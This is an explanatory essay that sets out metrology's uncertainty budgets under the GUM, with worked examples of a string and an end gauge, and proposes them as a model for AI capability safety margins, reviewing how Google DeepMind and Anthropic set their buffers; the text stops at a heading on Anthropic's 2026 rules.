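# Measurement uncertainty budgets as a model for AI capability safety margins

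## What is an uncertainty budget, and why might AI evaluators want one?

An uncertainty budget is a table that lists the sources of doubt about a measured value, with the size of each, and combines them into a single figure. It is a tool of metrology, the science of measurement, and the rules for drawing one up come from the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which a group of international bodies first published in 1993. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to evaluate uncertainty and identify its main sources.

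Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar problem. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. Because the tests are imperfect, the companies need to leave a margin and act before a model reaches that level. They seldom explain how large the margin should be or what calculation supports it.

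### A piece of string

Take a piece of string that must be no longer than 5.03 metres. Someone lays a tape measure along it ten times and gets an average of 5.017 metres, which looks like a pass with 13 millimetres to spare. It may not be one. A gap of 13 millimetres means one thing if the reading is good to a millimetre and another if it is good to two centimetres, and the bare average leaves that open. Some indication of quality is obligatory under JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the current edition of the GUM's main text, because without it nobody can compare a result with another result or with the value in a specification. (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the GUM.)

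Bell (1999) used the string, though not the 5.03-metre limit, to teach the method to technicians and managers in the UK National Physical Laboratory's *A Beginner's Guide to Uncertainty of Measurement*. The measurand, the quantity a measurement is meant to determine, is the string's length. A measurand must be defined precisely enough to have a single value at the accuracy wanted. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. "The length of the bar" is an adequate definition for a result good to a millimetre, but for a result good to a micrometre, the definition must also specify the temperature and air pressure.

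Error is the difference between the measured value and the true value, and nobody can know it exactly because nobody knows the true value. Uncertainty is a number for the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) explains that uncertainty describes how large the error might be. A careless reading may, by luck, have almost no error and still have a large uncertainty.

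A measurer who knows the cause and rough size of an error can correct for it, but the correction has an uncertainty of its own. Bell's string has a few slight bends in it, so the measured length is too short. She guesses the shortfall at 0.2 percent, about 10 millimetres, and adds that to the average to get 5.027 metres. That guess could be wrong by up to 10 millimetres either way, and this uncertainty goes into the budget.

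| Source of doubt | Basis for its size | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the tape | Certificate: 0.1% of the reading, at two standard deviations | 2.5 mm |
| String not lying straight | Guess: up to 10 mm either side of the correction | 5.8 mm |
| Placing the tape | Spread of the ten readings | 0.7 mm |
| **Combined** | | **6.4 mm** |

The last column gives every uncertainty as a standard deviation so that the entries can be compared. Bell has a fourth line, for reading the scale to the nearest millimetre, but at 0.3 millimetres it is too small to change the total. The total is smaller than the plain sum of the lines because independent uncertainties partly cancel; the next section gives the formulas. Doubling the total gives an interval of about 13 millimetres either side of the result, in which Bell has roughly 95 percent confidence. JCGM, in its official vocabulary,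 expects a full budget to contain more, including the measurement model (the equation that links the measurand to the quantities it is calculated from) and any dependence between the lines.

The string's corrected length is 5.027 metres, give or take 0.013, so it could lie anywhere from 5.014 to 5.040 metres. The limit of 5.03 metres falls inside that range, so under Bell's rule no firm conclusion about compliance is possible. For the whole range to fall within the limit, the average tape reading would have had to be 5.007 metres or less. That is a margin of 23 millimetres below the limit, of which 10 correct for the bends and 13 cover the remaining uncertainty. Because the budget lists these amounts separately, anyone who disputes the margin can find the entry they disagree with.

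The table also shows which improvements would reduce the uncertainty most. Measuring a hundred times instead of ten would cut the combined uncertainty by less than a tenth of a millimetre, and a perfect tape would reduce it only to about 5.8 millimetres. Pulling the string straight would help far more, since the bends account for over four fifths of the combined variance (the square of the standard deviation). Repeated measurements could not have revealed the bends, because they shorten every reading alike.

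### How metrologists agreed on a method

In 1977 laboratories in different countries had no common way of stating uncertainty. That year the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), the highest authority in metrology, asked its bureau, the BIPM, to address the problem with the national standards laboratories. The BIPM sent a detailed questionnaire to 32 of them and received 21 replies by early 1979. Almost all the respondents thought it was important to have an agreed procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be.

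The BIPM then brought together experts from 11 national laboratories, who wrote Recommendation INC-1 (1980). They divided the components of uncertainty into those evaluated by statistics and those evaluated by any other means, and expressed both as standard deviations. They discouraged the older term "systematic uncertainty" as misleading. They also wanted any detailed report to list every component with the method used to obtain its value, which is in substance an uncertainty budget.

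The CIPM approved the recommendation in 1981, reaffirmed it in 1986, and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which was closer to the needs of industry and commerce, to write a full guide. The guide appeared in 1993, with a corrected reprint in 1995. In 1997 the seven organisations behind it set up the JCGM to maintain it, and in 2008 the committee reissued the 1995 text with minor corrections as JCGM 100:2008.

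Since 2017, the name GUM has covered a suite of documents. The suite's introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), lists twelve parts, six available and six planned. The 1995 text, which most people will encounter first under the name GUM, is now part 3.

In its 2008 text, JCGM explains how to work out an uncertainty but not how to use it, for example to decide whether a course of action is safe. A separate part, from 2012, covers comparing a result with a limit. There the user chooses a stricter limit for measured values, trading the risk of accepting a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. Metrologists call the gap between the two limits a guard band, which was 13 millimetres in the string example.

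### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. For example, Anthropic tested its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk by running trials of how much it helped novices, testing it on parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Finding out whether a model would tend to do harm with its abilities requires different tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes this distinction between ability and tendency from Shevlane and colleagues (2023).

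A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found thresholds in nine of the twelve company safety policies it surveyed for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Choosing a threshold, like choosing the limit on the string, is a separate task from working out how well one can measure.

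Most of these thresholds are defined only in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, in the version METR surveyed, is the point at which a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. An uncertainty budget needs a quantity with a unit, and "meaningful help" has none. One candidate is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The same model would have a shorter horizon at an 80 percent success rate, so the figure is hard to interpret without the rate.

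Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a time horizon of eight hours, and a model's measured time horizon is two hours (both numbers are invented). The capability margin is the distance kept between measured capability and the threshold, here a factor of four. A measurement of seven hours and fifty minutes would also be below the threshold, but few people would find it reassuring.

The test may not have drawn out all that the model can do. This elicitation shortfall resembles the bent string, since the reading comes out low for a reason the tester knows about. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test it would have passed with a cleverer prompt, and METR warns that without a dedicated effort, testers may significantly underestimate a model. OpenAI's policy was to treat any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Test questions that leaked into a model's training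 data can push its score up. The direction of the error is less certain for the wider question of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether chemical and biological evaluations under- or overestimate risk, partly because real projects may combine several AI systems while tests generally assess one at a time, and because some results stay secret.

A model's capability can also increase after release, when people give it tools such as web search or code execution, write better prompts, train it further on a narrow task (fine-tuning), or let it spend more computation on each answer. These changes are called post-release enhancement. Extra computation matters most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because users can often get a better result by paying for more of it.

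Finally, developers keep training between one assessment and the next. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for meeting the EU's AI Act, calls for lighter tests at trigger points, which developers may define by elapsed time, training computation or other means. Naver, a Korean company, aimed to test quarterly, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Capability can still grow unmeasured between tests, and the growth allowance is the part of a margin that covers this growth.

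These last two have no good counterpart in the string example, because the string was the same before and after Bell measured it. Her guide does mention objects that change while being measured, such as an ice cube in a warm room, but a laboratory would normally measure such an object quickly or cool the room. An AI developer is trying to allow for a change that has not happened yet and that will come partly from people it does not control.

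### A margin with its working shown

Developers already have margins of a sort. One company's safety framework refers to a "safety buffer", which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets as covering improvements made after testing. The paper scores the company's explanation at 25 percent and asks which enhancements the company considered and what forecasts supported the buffer. An uncertainty budget would have to include answers to those questions.

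If new tools double the time horizon of the invented model with its factor of four, a developer with only a total knows just that the margin has halved. A developer that had entered a factor of 1.5 for post-release enhancement also knows that this entry was too small, and can check whether the error affects its other models. The budget's lines would also show, as they did for the string, when repeating the same test would waste money. JCGM wants uncertainties to be transferable, so that one result's uncertainty can be a component of another's, and outside testers could in principle reuse a developer's entries.

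A developer could build its capability margin line by line, as a laboratory builds an uncertainty budget, but this is a proposal, and AI evaluators have no established practice of the kind. The nearest work by metrologists concerns the uncertainty of a model's outputs, whereas a capability margin concerns uncertainty in measurements of the model itself. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) finds that the GUM can in principle handle models that predict a number but does not cover models that sort things into classes.

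Some metrologists might object to calling AI evaluation "measurement". Bell notes that a test ending in pass or fail is often not a measurement, although measurements may feed into it. JCGM now allows the thing measured to be a virtual object and the process to be largely computational, but it still requires comparison with a measurement standard, and AI evaluation has no agreed equivalent of the metre.

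Putting a number on each line is harder. Bell could guess at 10 millimetres because the bends in a string are visible, and could check the guess by pulling the string straight. Evaluators don't yet have a comparable way to measure everything a model can do. They could still use the GUM's arithmetic if they found defensible sizes for the shortfall, later enhancement and growth, but without those a budget would make a guess look more precise than it is.

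## How does the GUM combine many doubts into one number?

Bell's budget for the string ended in a total of 6.4 millimetres, well below the sum of its lines. To reach such a total, people following the GUM write an equation for the result, find a standard uncertainty for each quantity in it, work out how strongly the result responds to each quantity, and combine the uncertainties, weighting each by that response. If they need an interval as well as a standard deviation, they then multiply the total by a stated factor.

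### An equation for the result

People seldom read the quantity they want straight off an instrument. They calculate it from other quantities, and the measurement model sets out the calculation:

Y = f(X1, X2, ..., XN)

Here Y is the measurand, the Xs are the input quantities, and f stands for whatever calculation turns the inputs into Y. JCGM gives the example of the power P that a resistor turns into heat. Resistance changes with temperature, so the equation needs the voltage V, the resistance R0 at a reference temperature t0, the rate α at which resistance changes with temperature, and the actual temperature t:

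P = V² / (R0 × [1 + α(t − t0)])

For Bell's string, the equation adds the average tape reading, a correction for the bends, and a correction for any fault in the tape. She took the tape correction to be zero, but it still belongs in the equation because zero is only her best estimate. Under JCGM's rule, f should contain every quantity, including corrections, that can add significantly to the uncertainty.

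The equation may exist only as a computer program, or someone may have established part of it by experiment. Some inputs come from readings taken on the day, and others from a calibration certificate or a handbook. If the data show that the equation describes the measurement too crudely for the accuracy wanted, the measurer has to add inputs. The resistor might need one for uneven heating along its length, or for air pressure. An effect that nobody has thought of is missing from the equation and therefore from the budget, and JCGM accepts that no evaluation of uncertainty can allow for it.

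### Type A: scatter between readings

The easiest doubt to put a number on is the scatter between repeated readings. Take n readings of one input, q1 to qn. Their average is the best estimate of the input. The experimental standard deviation s describes how far single readings stray from that average:

s² = [(q1 − average)² + ... + (qn − average)²] / (n − 1)

An average strays less than single readings do, because high and low readings partly cancel. Its standard uncertainty is

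u = s / √n

so four times as many readings halve it. Metrologists call this a Type A evaluation, meaning that the standard uncertainty comes from a statistical analysis of repeated observations. The divisor n − 1 is the number of degrees of freedom, the count of independent pieces of information about the scatter. It is one less than n because the deviations from an average always add up to zero, so anyone who knows n − 1 of them can work out the last.

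JCGM illustrates this with twenty invented temperature readings between 96.90 and 102.72 °C. Their average is 100.14 °C and their sample standard deviation is 1.49 °C, so the average has a standard uncertainty of 1.49/√20, or 0.33 °C, with 19 degrees of freedom.

JCGM holds that such figures depend on judgement, even though some people call them objective. The formula is only as good as the repeated readings. If the procedure includes setting the instrument to zero, the operator should reset it before every reading. If the measurand is a property of a material, ten readings on one specimen repeat only part of the measurement, and the budget needs a further component for differences between specimens. Conditions may also drift during the readings, which the measurer can check by comparing the average of the first half with that of the second.

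A laboratory that has used a method for years can estimate its uncertainty better from earlier measurements than from today's few readings. Suppose 25 earlier comparisons gave a standard deviation of 13 nanometres, and today's result is the average of five readings. The standard uncertainty of that average is 13/√5, or 5.8 nanometres, with the 24 degrees of freedom of the earlier comparisons.

### Type B: everything else

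Many doubts, like the one about the bends in Bell's string, never show up as scatter in repeated readings. The measurer estimates a standard deviation for each of these from earlier data, certificates, manufacturers' specifications, handbooks or experience. This is called a Type B evaluation. JCGM gives conversions for most forms of this information.

| What the measurer knows | Standard uncertainty | JCGM's example |
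|---|---|---|
| A quoted uncertainty at a stated number of standard deviations | Divide by that number | 1 kg weight: 240 µg at three standard deviations gives 80 µg |
| A quoted interval with 99% confidence | Divide by 2.58 (1.96 for 95%, 1.64 for 90%) | 10 Ω resistor: 129 µΩ gives 50 µΩ |
| An even chance that the value lies within a of the estimate | 1.48 × a | Machined part: 0.04 mm gives 0.06 mm |
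| About a two in three chance that it lies within a | a | None given |
| Near certainty that it lies within a, and nothing more | a/√3 | Temperature of 96 to 104 °C gives 2.3 °C |
| Near certainty that it lies within a, with the middle more likely | a/√6 | The same range gives 1.6 °C |

The table's last two lines apply when an evaluator can state only limits. If every value between the limits seems equally likely, the distribution is a rectangle, and the average squared distance from its centre is a²/3, which has a square root of a/√3, or about 0.58a. Bell used this rule for the bends, where 10 millimetres became 5.8. If values near the limits seem less likely than values near the middle, a triangle is more realistic and gives 0.41a. If the limits are really the three-standard-deviation points of a normal distribution (the bell curve), the result is a/3. JCGM remarks that these results are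 surprisingly close, given how much more knowledge a normal distribution requires than a rectangle. The largest is about 1.7 times the smallest, so an evaluator usually gains more by working on the width of the limits than on the shape of the distribution between them.

The upper and lower limits may not be equally far from the best estimate. A handbook might give the thermal expansion of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with a smallest possible value of 16.40 and a largest of 16.92. JCGM's simplest method is to assume a rectangular distribution over the whole range and divide its width by √12, which gives an uncertainty of 0.15. The measurer can also move the estimate to the middle of the range, 16.66, which changes the reported value but leaves the uncertainty at 0.15.

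In some cases the error can only be in one direction. A chemist who adds a reagent until an indicator triggers always adds slightly too much. If the excess could be anything from zero to a maximum of C, the chemist subtracts the best estimate, C/2, and this correction has a standard uncertainty of C/√12.

JCGM warns against including a doubt as a Type B entry if it already shows in the scatter of the readings, since that would count it twice. It also recommends collecting more data about any entry that is based only on limits and makes up a large part of the total, such as Bell's 5.8 millimetres for the bends.

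### Why the two types count equally

The letters A and B describe how an uncertainty was evaluated, not whether it is random or systematic. The same uncertainty can be either, depending on how the measurement is used. Suppose a laboratory weighs a metal standard many times and writes the average on a certificate. The scatter of the weighings is random for the laboratory, but any error left in the average is fixed for everyone who later relies on the certificate, and it shifts all their results in the same direction. JCGM avoids this confusion by classifying only the method of evaluation, and it treats all the resulting standard uncertainties alike.

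Older treatments objected to mixing the two because they defined probability as the frequency with which something happens over many repetitions, and an offset that never varies has no frequency. JCGM instead treats probability as a degree of belief. Someone gives an event a probability of one half if they would as soon bet on it as against it. Under this interpretation, limits taken from a specification or an engineer's experience define a valid distribution. Metrologists still disagree about which interpretation to use.

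JCGM also has a practical reason for not ranking Type A above Type B. A standard deviation calculated from a few readings is itself only a poor estimate. For n normally distributed readings, its relative uncertainty is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)). It is 76 percent for two readings, 36 percent for five, 24 percent for ten and still 10 percent for fifty. An engineer who can judge the size of an effect to within 25 percent therefore does about as well as someone who takes ten readings.

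The comparison is fair only if the engineer knows the effect that well. JCGM says that a Type B evaluation usually draws on comparatively reliable information, such as certificates and long experience of an instrument. The 24 percent figure does not support a judgement based on little evidence. The condition matters for an AI capability margin, because several of its entries would have to be Type B and the record of past cases is short.

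### The law of propagation

Some inputs affect the result more than others. In the resistor example the power depends on the square of the voltage, so a voltage 1 percent higher gives a power about 2 percent higher, while a resistance 1 percent higher gives a power about 1 percent lower. The sensitivity coefficient c of an input is the change in the result per unit change in that input with the others held fixed, which is the partial derivative of f. Without calculus, one can run the calculation twice, with the input raised and then lowered by its standard uncertainty, and take half the difference between the answers. That gives c × u, the input's contribution to the uncertainty of the result. One can also find c by experiment, changing one condition in the laboratory and measuring how far the result moves.

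If the inputs are independent, the combined standard uncertainty u(y) follows from

u(y)² = (c1 u1)² + (c2 u2)² + ... + (cN uN)²

which JCGM calls the law of propagation of uncertainty. The squares have a simple origin. For small deviations, the deviation of the result is the sum of the inputs' deviations, each multiplied by its sensitivity coefficient. Squaring that sum produces the squares of the separate terms and also products of different terms. When inputs are independent, the products are as likely to be negative as positive and average out to zero, which leaves the squares.

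JCGM works the calculation through for a digital voltmeter. Repeated readings average 0.928571 volts, with a Type A standard uncertainty of 12 microvolts. The manufacturer's specification for an instrument one to two years past its calibration allows an error of 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the 1-volt range, about 15 microvolts in all. JCGM treats this as the half-width of a rectangle, which gives 15/√3, or 8.7 microvolts. The model is the average reading plus a correction whose best estimate is zero, so both sensitivity coefficients are 1:

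u² = 12² + 8.7² = 219, so u = 15 microvolts

The plain sum would be about 21. Adding squares also makes large entries dominate, so a contribution a third the size of the biggest one raises the total by only about 5 percent.

When the model multiplies and divides its inputs instead of adding them, the same rule applies to relative uncertainties. In one of JCGM's examples, the result is the product of three averages with relative uncertainties of 0.25, 0.57 and 0.82 percent, and its relative uncertainty is 1.03 percent. Taking logarithms turns the product into an exact sum, so the law applies to the logarithms without approximating the model. A capability margin expressed as a factor, such as the factor of four between time horizons of two and eight hours, is a quotient, so it can be treated the same way.

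### When doubts share a cause

The products average out only if the inputs are independent. Otherwise a further term has to stay in. For two inputs:

u(y)² = (c1 u1)² + (c2 u2)² + 2r (c1 u1)(c2 u2)

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to +1. It is zero when the error in one input gives no information about the error in the other, and +1 when the two errors rise and fall together in exact proportion. With more than two inputs, each pair has a term like the last one.

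In JCGM's example, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors of about 1,000 ohms each against one standard resistor, whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 ohm. The comparisons add almost no uncertainty. The laboratory then connects the ten resistors in series to make a reference of 10,000 ohms. The standard uncertainty of this reference is 10 × 0.1, or 1 ohm, because any error in the standard affects all ten resistors in the same way. If the standard's true value is 0.1 ohm above its certified value, every resistor is also 0.1 ohm above its assigned value, and the errors add instead of cancelling. Treating the ten uncertainties as independent would give √10 × 0.1, or 0.32 ohm, which is too small.

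The correlation does not have to be perfect to have this effect. If each comparison had its own uncertainty, as large as that of the standard, JCGM puts the correlation between any two resistors at about 0.5. The independent parts then combine to 0.32 ohm and the shared part is still 1 ohm, which gives a combined uncertainty of 1.05 ohms. The shared part accounts for about nine tenths of the combined variance.

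Correlation can also lower a result's uncertainty. In another example JCGM derives a circuit component's resistance and its reactance (the part of its opposition to alternating current that comes from storing energy instead of turning it into heat) from five sets of simultaneous readings of voltage, current and phase angle. The voltage and phase readings tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.86. Counting the correlations gives the resistance a standard uncertainty of 0.071 ohm, while ignoring them gives 0.195 ohm, nearly three times as much. For the reactance, ignoring the correlations understates the uncertainty, giving 0.201 ohm instead of 0.295.

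Often the cleanest remedy is to rewrite the model so that the common cause is a separate input. The total of the ten resistors is the value of the standard multiplied by the sum of ten measured ratios, each close to 1. The standard now appears once, with a sensitivity coefficient of 10, and the simple law gives the same 1 ohm uncertainty without a correlation term. The budget also shows that this uncertainty comes from the standard.

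Estimating r is harder. JCGM recommends varying the inputs together in an experiment where that is feasible, and using judgement where it is not. It also lets the evaluator treat the correlation as zero when there is too little information to evaluate it. But JCGM's 2023 introduction warns that leaving out dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions when someone compares a result with a limit. In a safety margin, assuming zero would often be optimistic, because a weak testing team, for example, could make several entries too low at once. An evaluator who cannot estimate the correlations can still put an upper bound on the total, because no set of correlations can raise it above the plain sum of the contributions. For Bell's string, that sum would be about 9 millimetres, compared with her total of 6.4.

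### From a standard deviation to an interval

A combined standard uncertainty covers only about two thirds of the plausible values if the distribution is normal. For health, safety and commerce, people often want a wider interval, so the measurer multiplies the combined figure by a coverage factor k to get the expanded uncertainty:

U = k × u(y)

JCGM puts k between 2 and 3 in most cases. A k of 2 gives roughly 95 percent confidence and a k of 3 roughly 99 percent, under three conditions. The result should depend on a fair number of inputs that contribute comparable amounts, since the sum of many independent effects tends towards a normal distribution even when the individual effects are not normal. (The sum of three rectangular distributions of equal width is already close to normal.) The linear approximation has to hold, and the combined uncertainty has to be reasonably well known. Reports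 should always state k, so that a later user can divide the reported uncertainty by it to recover the standard uncertainty.

Multiplying by k adds no information, as JCGM points out. Choosing k also doesn't set a safety limit, which metrologists handle separately with guard bands. JCGM sees little sense in distinguishing a 95 percent interval from a 94 or 96 percent one, and it considers intervals of 99 percent and above especially hard to justify, because people usually know very little about the extremes of the distributions they have assumed. A margin against a rare and severe outcome depends on those extremes.

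When the combined uncertainty rests on thin evidence, k has to grow. The measurer first works out the effective degrees of freedom, a rough measure of how much evidence stands behind the total, from the Welch–Satterthwaite formula:

effective degrees of freedom = u(y)⁴ / [(c1 u1)⁴/v1 + ... + (cN uN)⁴/vN]

where v1 to vN are the degrees of freedom of the separate entries. A statistical table (of Student's t-distribution) then gives the coverage factor. For 95 percent confidence it is 1.96 with unlimited degrees of freedom, 2.23 with ten, 2.57 with five and 4.30 with two.

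Type B entries have no number of observations from which to calculate degrees of freedom, so JCGM asks the evaluator to judge how reliable each entry is. An entry with relative uncertainty p gets 1/(2p²) degrees of freedom, which is eight if the entry is reliable to 25 percent and two if it is reliable to 50 percent. If the evaluator regards the limits as exactly known, the degrees of freedom are infinite and the entry drops out of the denominator of the Welch-Satterthwaite formula. JCGM says this is often realistic because people commonly choose limits that the value is extremely unlikely to exceed.

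The string example shows how much that judgement can matter. Bell used k = 2 and got 13 millimetres. If her limits for the bends are truly limits, that is generous, covering about 98 percent of the possibilities, because a rectangular distribution has no tails. If she instead trusted the 5.8 millimetres for the bends only to within half its value, the standard uncertainties would stay the same, but that entry would have two degrees of freedom and the total about three. The coverage factor would rise to about 3.2 and the expanded uncertainty to about 20 millimetres. The average tape reading would then have to be about 30 millimetres below the limit, instead of 23, for the whole range to pass.

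### When the straight-line approximation fails

The law of propagation treats f as a straight line near the best estimate. This is usually adequate, but it can go badly wrong where the curve is flat. For example, a ruler used to measure the height of a column of liquid may lean a little. The best estimate of the lean is zero, and the curve is flat there, so the sensitivity coefficient is zero and the lean drops out of the budget. Yet a lean in either direction makes the reading too long. By JCGM's formulas for this case, a standard uncertainty of 2 degrees in the lean calls for a correction of about 0.6 millimetres on a one-metre column, and the correction has a standard uncertainty of about 0.9 millimetres. The straight-line approximation gives zero for both.

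One solution is to add further terms to the approximation. Another is the Monte Carlo method, which JCGM covers in a separate 2008 supplement, JCGM 101. The evaluator gives every input a full probability distribution. Many thousands of times, a computer picks a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the values through the model and stores the result. The stored results form a distribution for the measurand, which gives the evaluator the best estimate, the standard uncertainty and an interval. The procedure needs no sensitivity coefficients and no assumption that the result is normally distributed.

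According to the summary in ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), the method applies to any model with a single output, whatever distributions the inputs have. ISO/IEC also allows inputs that depend on one another, if the evaluator can specify their joint distribution. It lets the user choose between an interval with equal probability outside it on each side and the shortest interval that reaches the required coverage, which can differ noticeably for a lopsided distribution. Piano recommends Monte Carlo for complex or nonlinear models.

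Simulation requires the evaluator to state a complete distribution for each input, whereas the law of propagation needs only an estimate and a standard deviation. The thousands of runs can also give a false impression of thoroughness. A simulation of Bell's string would produce a smooth, detailed distribution, but most of its width would still come from her one guess about the bends.

### A finished budget

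An end gauge is a metal block of accurately known length that workshops use to check other instruments. JCGM works through the calibration of a 50-millimetre gauge by comparison with a standard gauge of the same nominal length. It simplified the case for teaching and warns that the data need not describe a real measurement, but the layout is that of a real budget. (JCGM's newer collection of examples, a committee draft from December 2024, takes its data from real measurements where possible, and covers a gauge-block calibration by both the law of propagation and Monte Carlo.)

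Both gauges expand with heat, and lengths count at 20 °C, so the model has to allow for temperature:

L = S + d − S × (Δa × T + a × ΔT)

L is the length to be found, S is the certified length of the standard, and d is the measured difference in length between the two gauges. T is how far the new gauge's temperature is from 20 °C, and a is the standard's rate of thermal expansion. ΔT and Δa are the differences between the two gauges in temperature and rate of expansion, and the best estimate of each is zero.

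| Source of doubt | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient (size) | Contribution | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of the standard gauge (S) | 25 nm | 1 | 25 nm | 18 |
| Measured difference between the gauges (d) | 9.7 nm | 1 | 9.7 nm | 25.6 |
| Expansion rate of the standard (a) | 1.2 millionths per °C | 0 | 0 | |
| Temperature of the test bed (T) | 0.41 °C | 0 | 0 | |
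| Difference in expansion rates (Δa) | 0.58 millionths per °C | 5 mm·°C | 2.9 nm | 50 |
| Difference in temperature (ΔT) | 0.029 °C | 575 nm per °C | 16.6 nm | 2 |
| **Combined** | | | **32 nm** | **16** |

This table illustrates nearly every rule in the method. The 25 nanometres is the 75 nanometres quoted on a certificate, divided by its coverage factor of 3. The 9.7 nanometres combines the 5.8 nanometres of scatter between readings with two doubts about the comparing instrument, of 3.9 and 6.7 nanometres. The laboratory expects the two gauges to be at the same temperature but allows for a difference of up to 0.05 °C either way, and dividing that limit by √3 gives 0.029 °C.

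The certified length of the standard is 50.000623 millimetres and the measured difference is 215 nanometres, so the new gauge is 50.000838 millimetres long. With 16 degrees of freedom, the coverage factor for 99 percent confidence is 2.92, which gives an expanded uncertainty of 93 nanometres.

The uncertainty stated on the standard's certificate accounts for over three fifths of the combined variance. A better calibrated standard would therefore lower the total substantially, whereas unlimited repeat readings would lower it only from 32 to 31 nanometres. The uncertainty from the temperature difference is smaller, but the laboratory trusts its estimate only to within 50 percent, and this component reduces the effective degrees of freedom more than all the others together. If the laboratory could treat the 0.05 °C limit on that difference as exactly known, the coverage factor would fall to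 about 2.7 and the expanded uncertainty to about 86 nanometres, with no change in the measurement.

The two zeros in the table hold only to a first approximation. An error in the test bed's temperature cancels if the gauges expand at exactly the same rate, but equal rates are only the best estimate. When JCGM adds the next term of the approximation, the doubts about temperature and about the difference in expansion rates together contribute 11.7 nanometres, more than the measured difference in length does. The combined standard uncertainty rises from 32 to 34 nanometres.

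## How are AI capability margins set today?

An auditor could check whether a budget like the one for the end gauge lists its components, gives each a number, states how to combine them, and lets an outsider redo the sum. AI developers' rules on margins do much worse on these tests. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both name some of the uncertainties a margin should cover, but neither quantifies them in its current account of how it judges a model's distance from a threshold. Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in 2024.

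### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set each one, it identifies the most likely paths to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, which a model should trigger if it might reach that level before its next full assessment. The gap between the two thresholds is the "safety buffer".

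By that definition the buffer is a growth allowance. Google DeepMind deals with post-release enhancement mainly in the test itself, by trying to give the model the software tools, extra computation and other aids that people are likely to use with it. This is like pulling Bell's string straight before measuring it. The margin still needs some room for aids that nobody thought of, and the company does not explain whether the buffer is meant to cover them.

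The company accepts that outsiders may work much harder than its testers to elicit a dangerous ability, and it concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. It makes an exception for the automation of AI research, because it doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into that than its own staff do. In that domain, it may therefore also judge a model by how much the model speeds up the company's own work. An uncertainty budget would record this as a reason for a smaller weak-elicitation entry in that domain, but the company doesn't give a number.

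A growth allowance also depends on how long a model's capabilities can grow between assessments, and Google DeepMind sets no fixed interval. It fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Staff judge this after each round of post-training (the tuning that follows a model's main training run), using evidence such as the model's size and benchmark scores.

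The company may test more often or adjust an alert threshold if progress makes the buffer look inadequate. It may also update an alert threshold that a model has already reached, provided it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That can be reasonable, just as a measurer may narrow a margin after learning that a tape is better than its certificate suggested. But the measurer's budget would show which entry had changed and by how much. If the company publishes neither the old buffer size nor the new one, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the threshold because it had learned more or because a model had crossed it.

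Google DeepMind says its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several changes in the April version but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a buffer of 6× in effective compute between the company's current models and a capability threshold. Effective compute multiplies growth in training computation by gains in algorithmic efficiency, so using three times the computation with algorithms that are three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. The company described its approach at the time as "building the airplane while flying it".

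After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy. The results are in its public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. The company's techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capability rose smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

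The October 2024 version dropped the figure. Anthropic instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, along with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. It also set two new triggers for a full reassessment: a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation methods. Both were still in force in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The company counted fine-tuning and elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

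If a developer retests at every fourfold increase, growth between tests can use up nearly a factor of four. A sixfold buffer then leaves a factor of 1.5 for everything else, including six months of new prompting methods and any weakness in the tests. Judging whether that is enough requires estimating the other entries in the same unit, which Anthropic said it could not do for the second trigger.

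The same review disclosed that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of its staff gave a more exact account, saying that there had been significant under-elicitation but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. That argument is sound if the distance was large enough, but the same distance also had to cover capability growth until the next test. A budget with separate lines for growth and weak elicitation would have shown whether one allowance was covering both.

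### Anthropic's rules since February 2026

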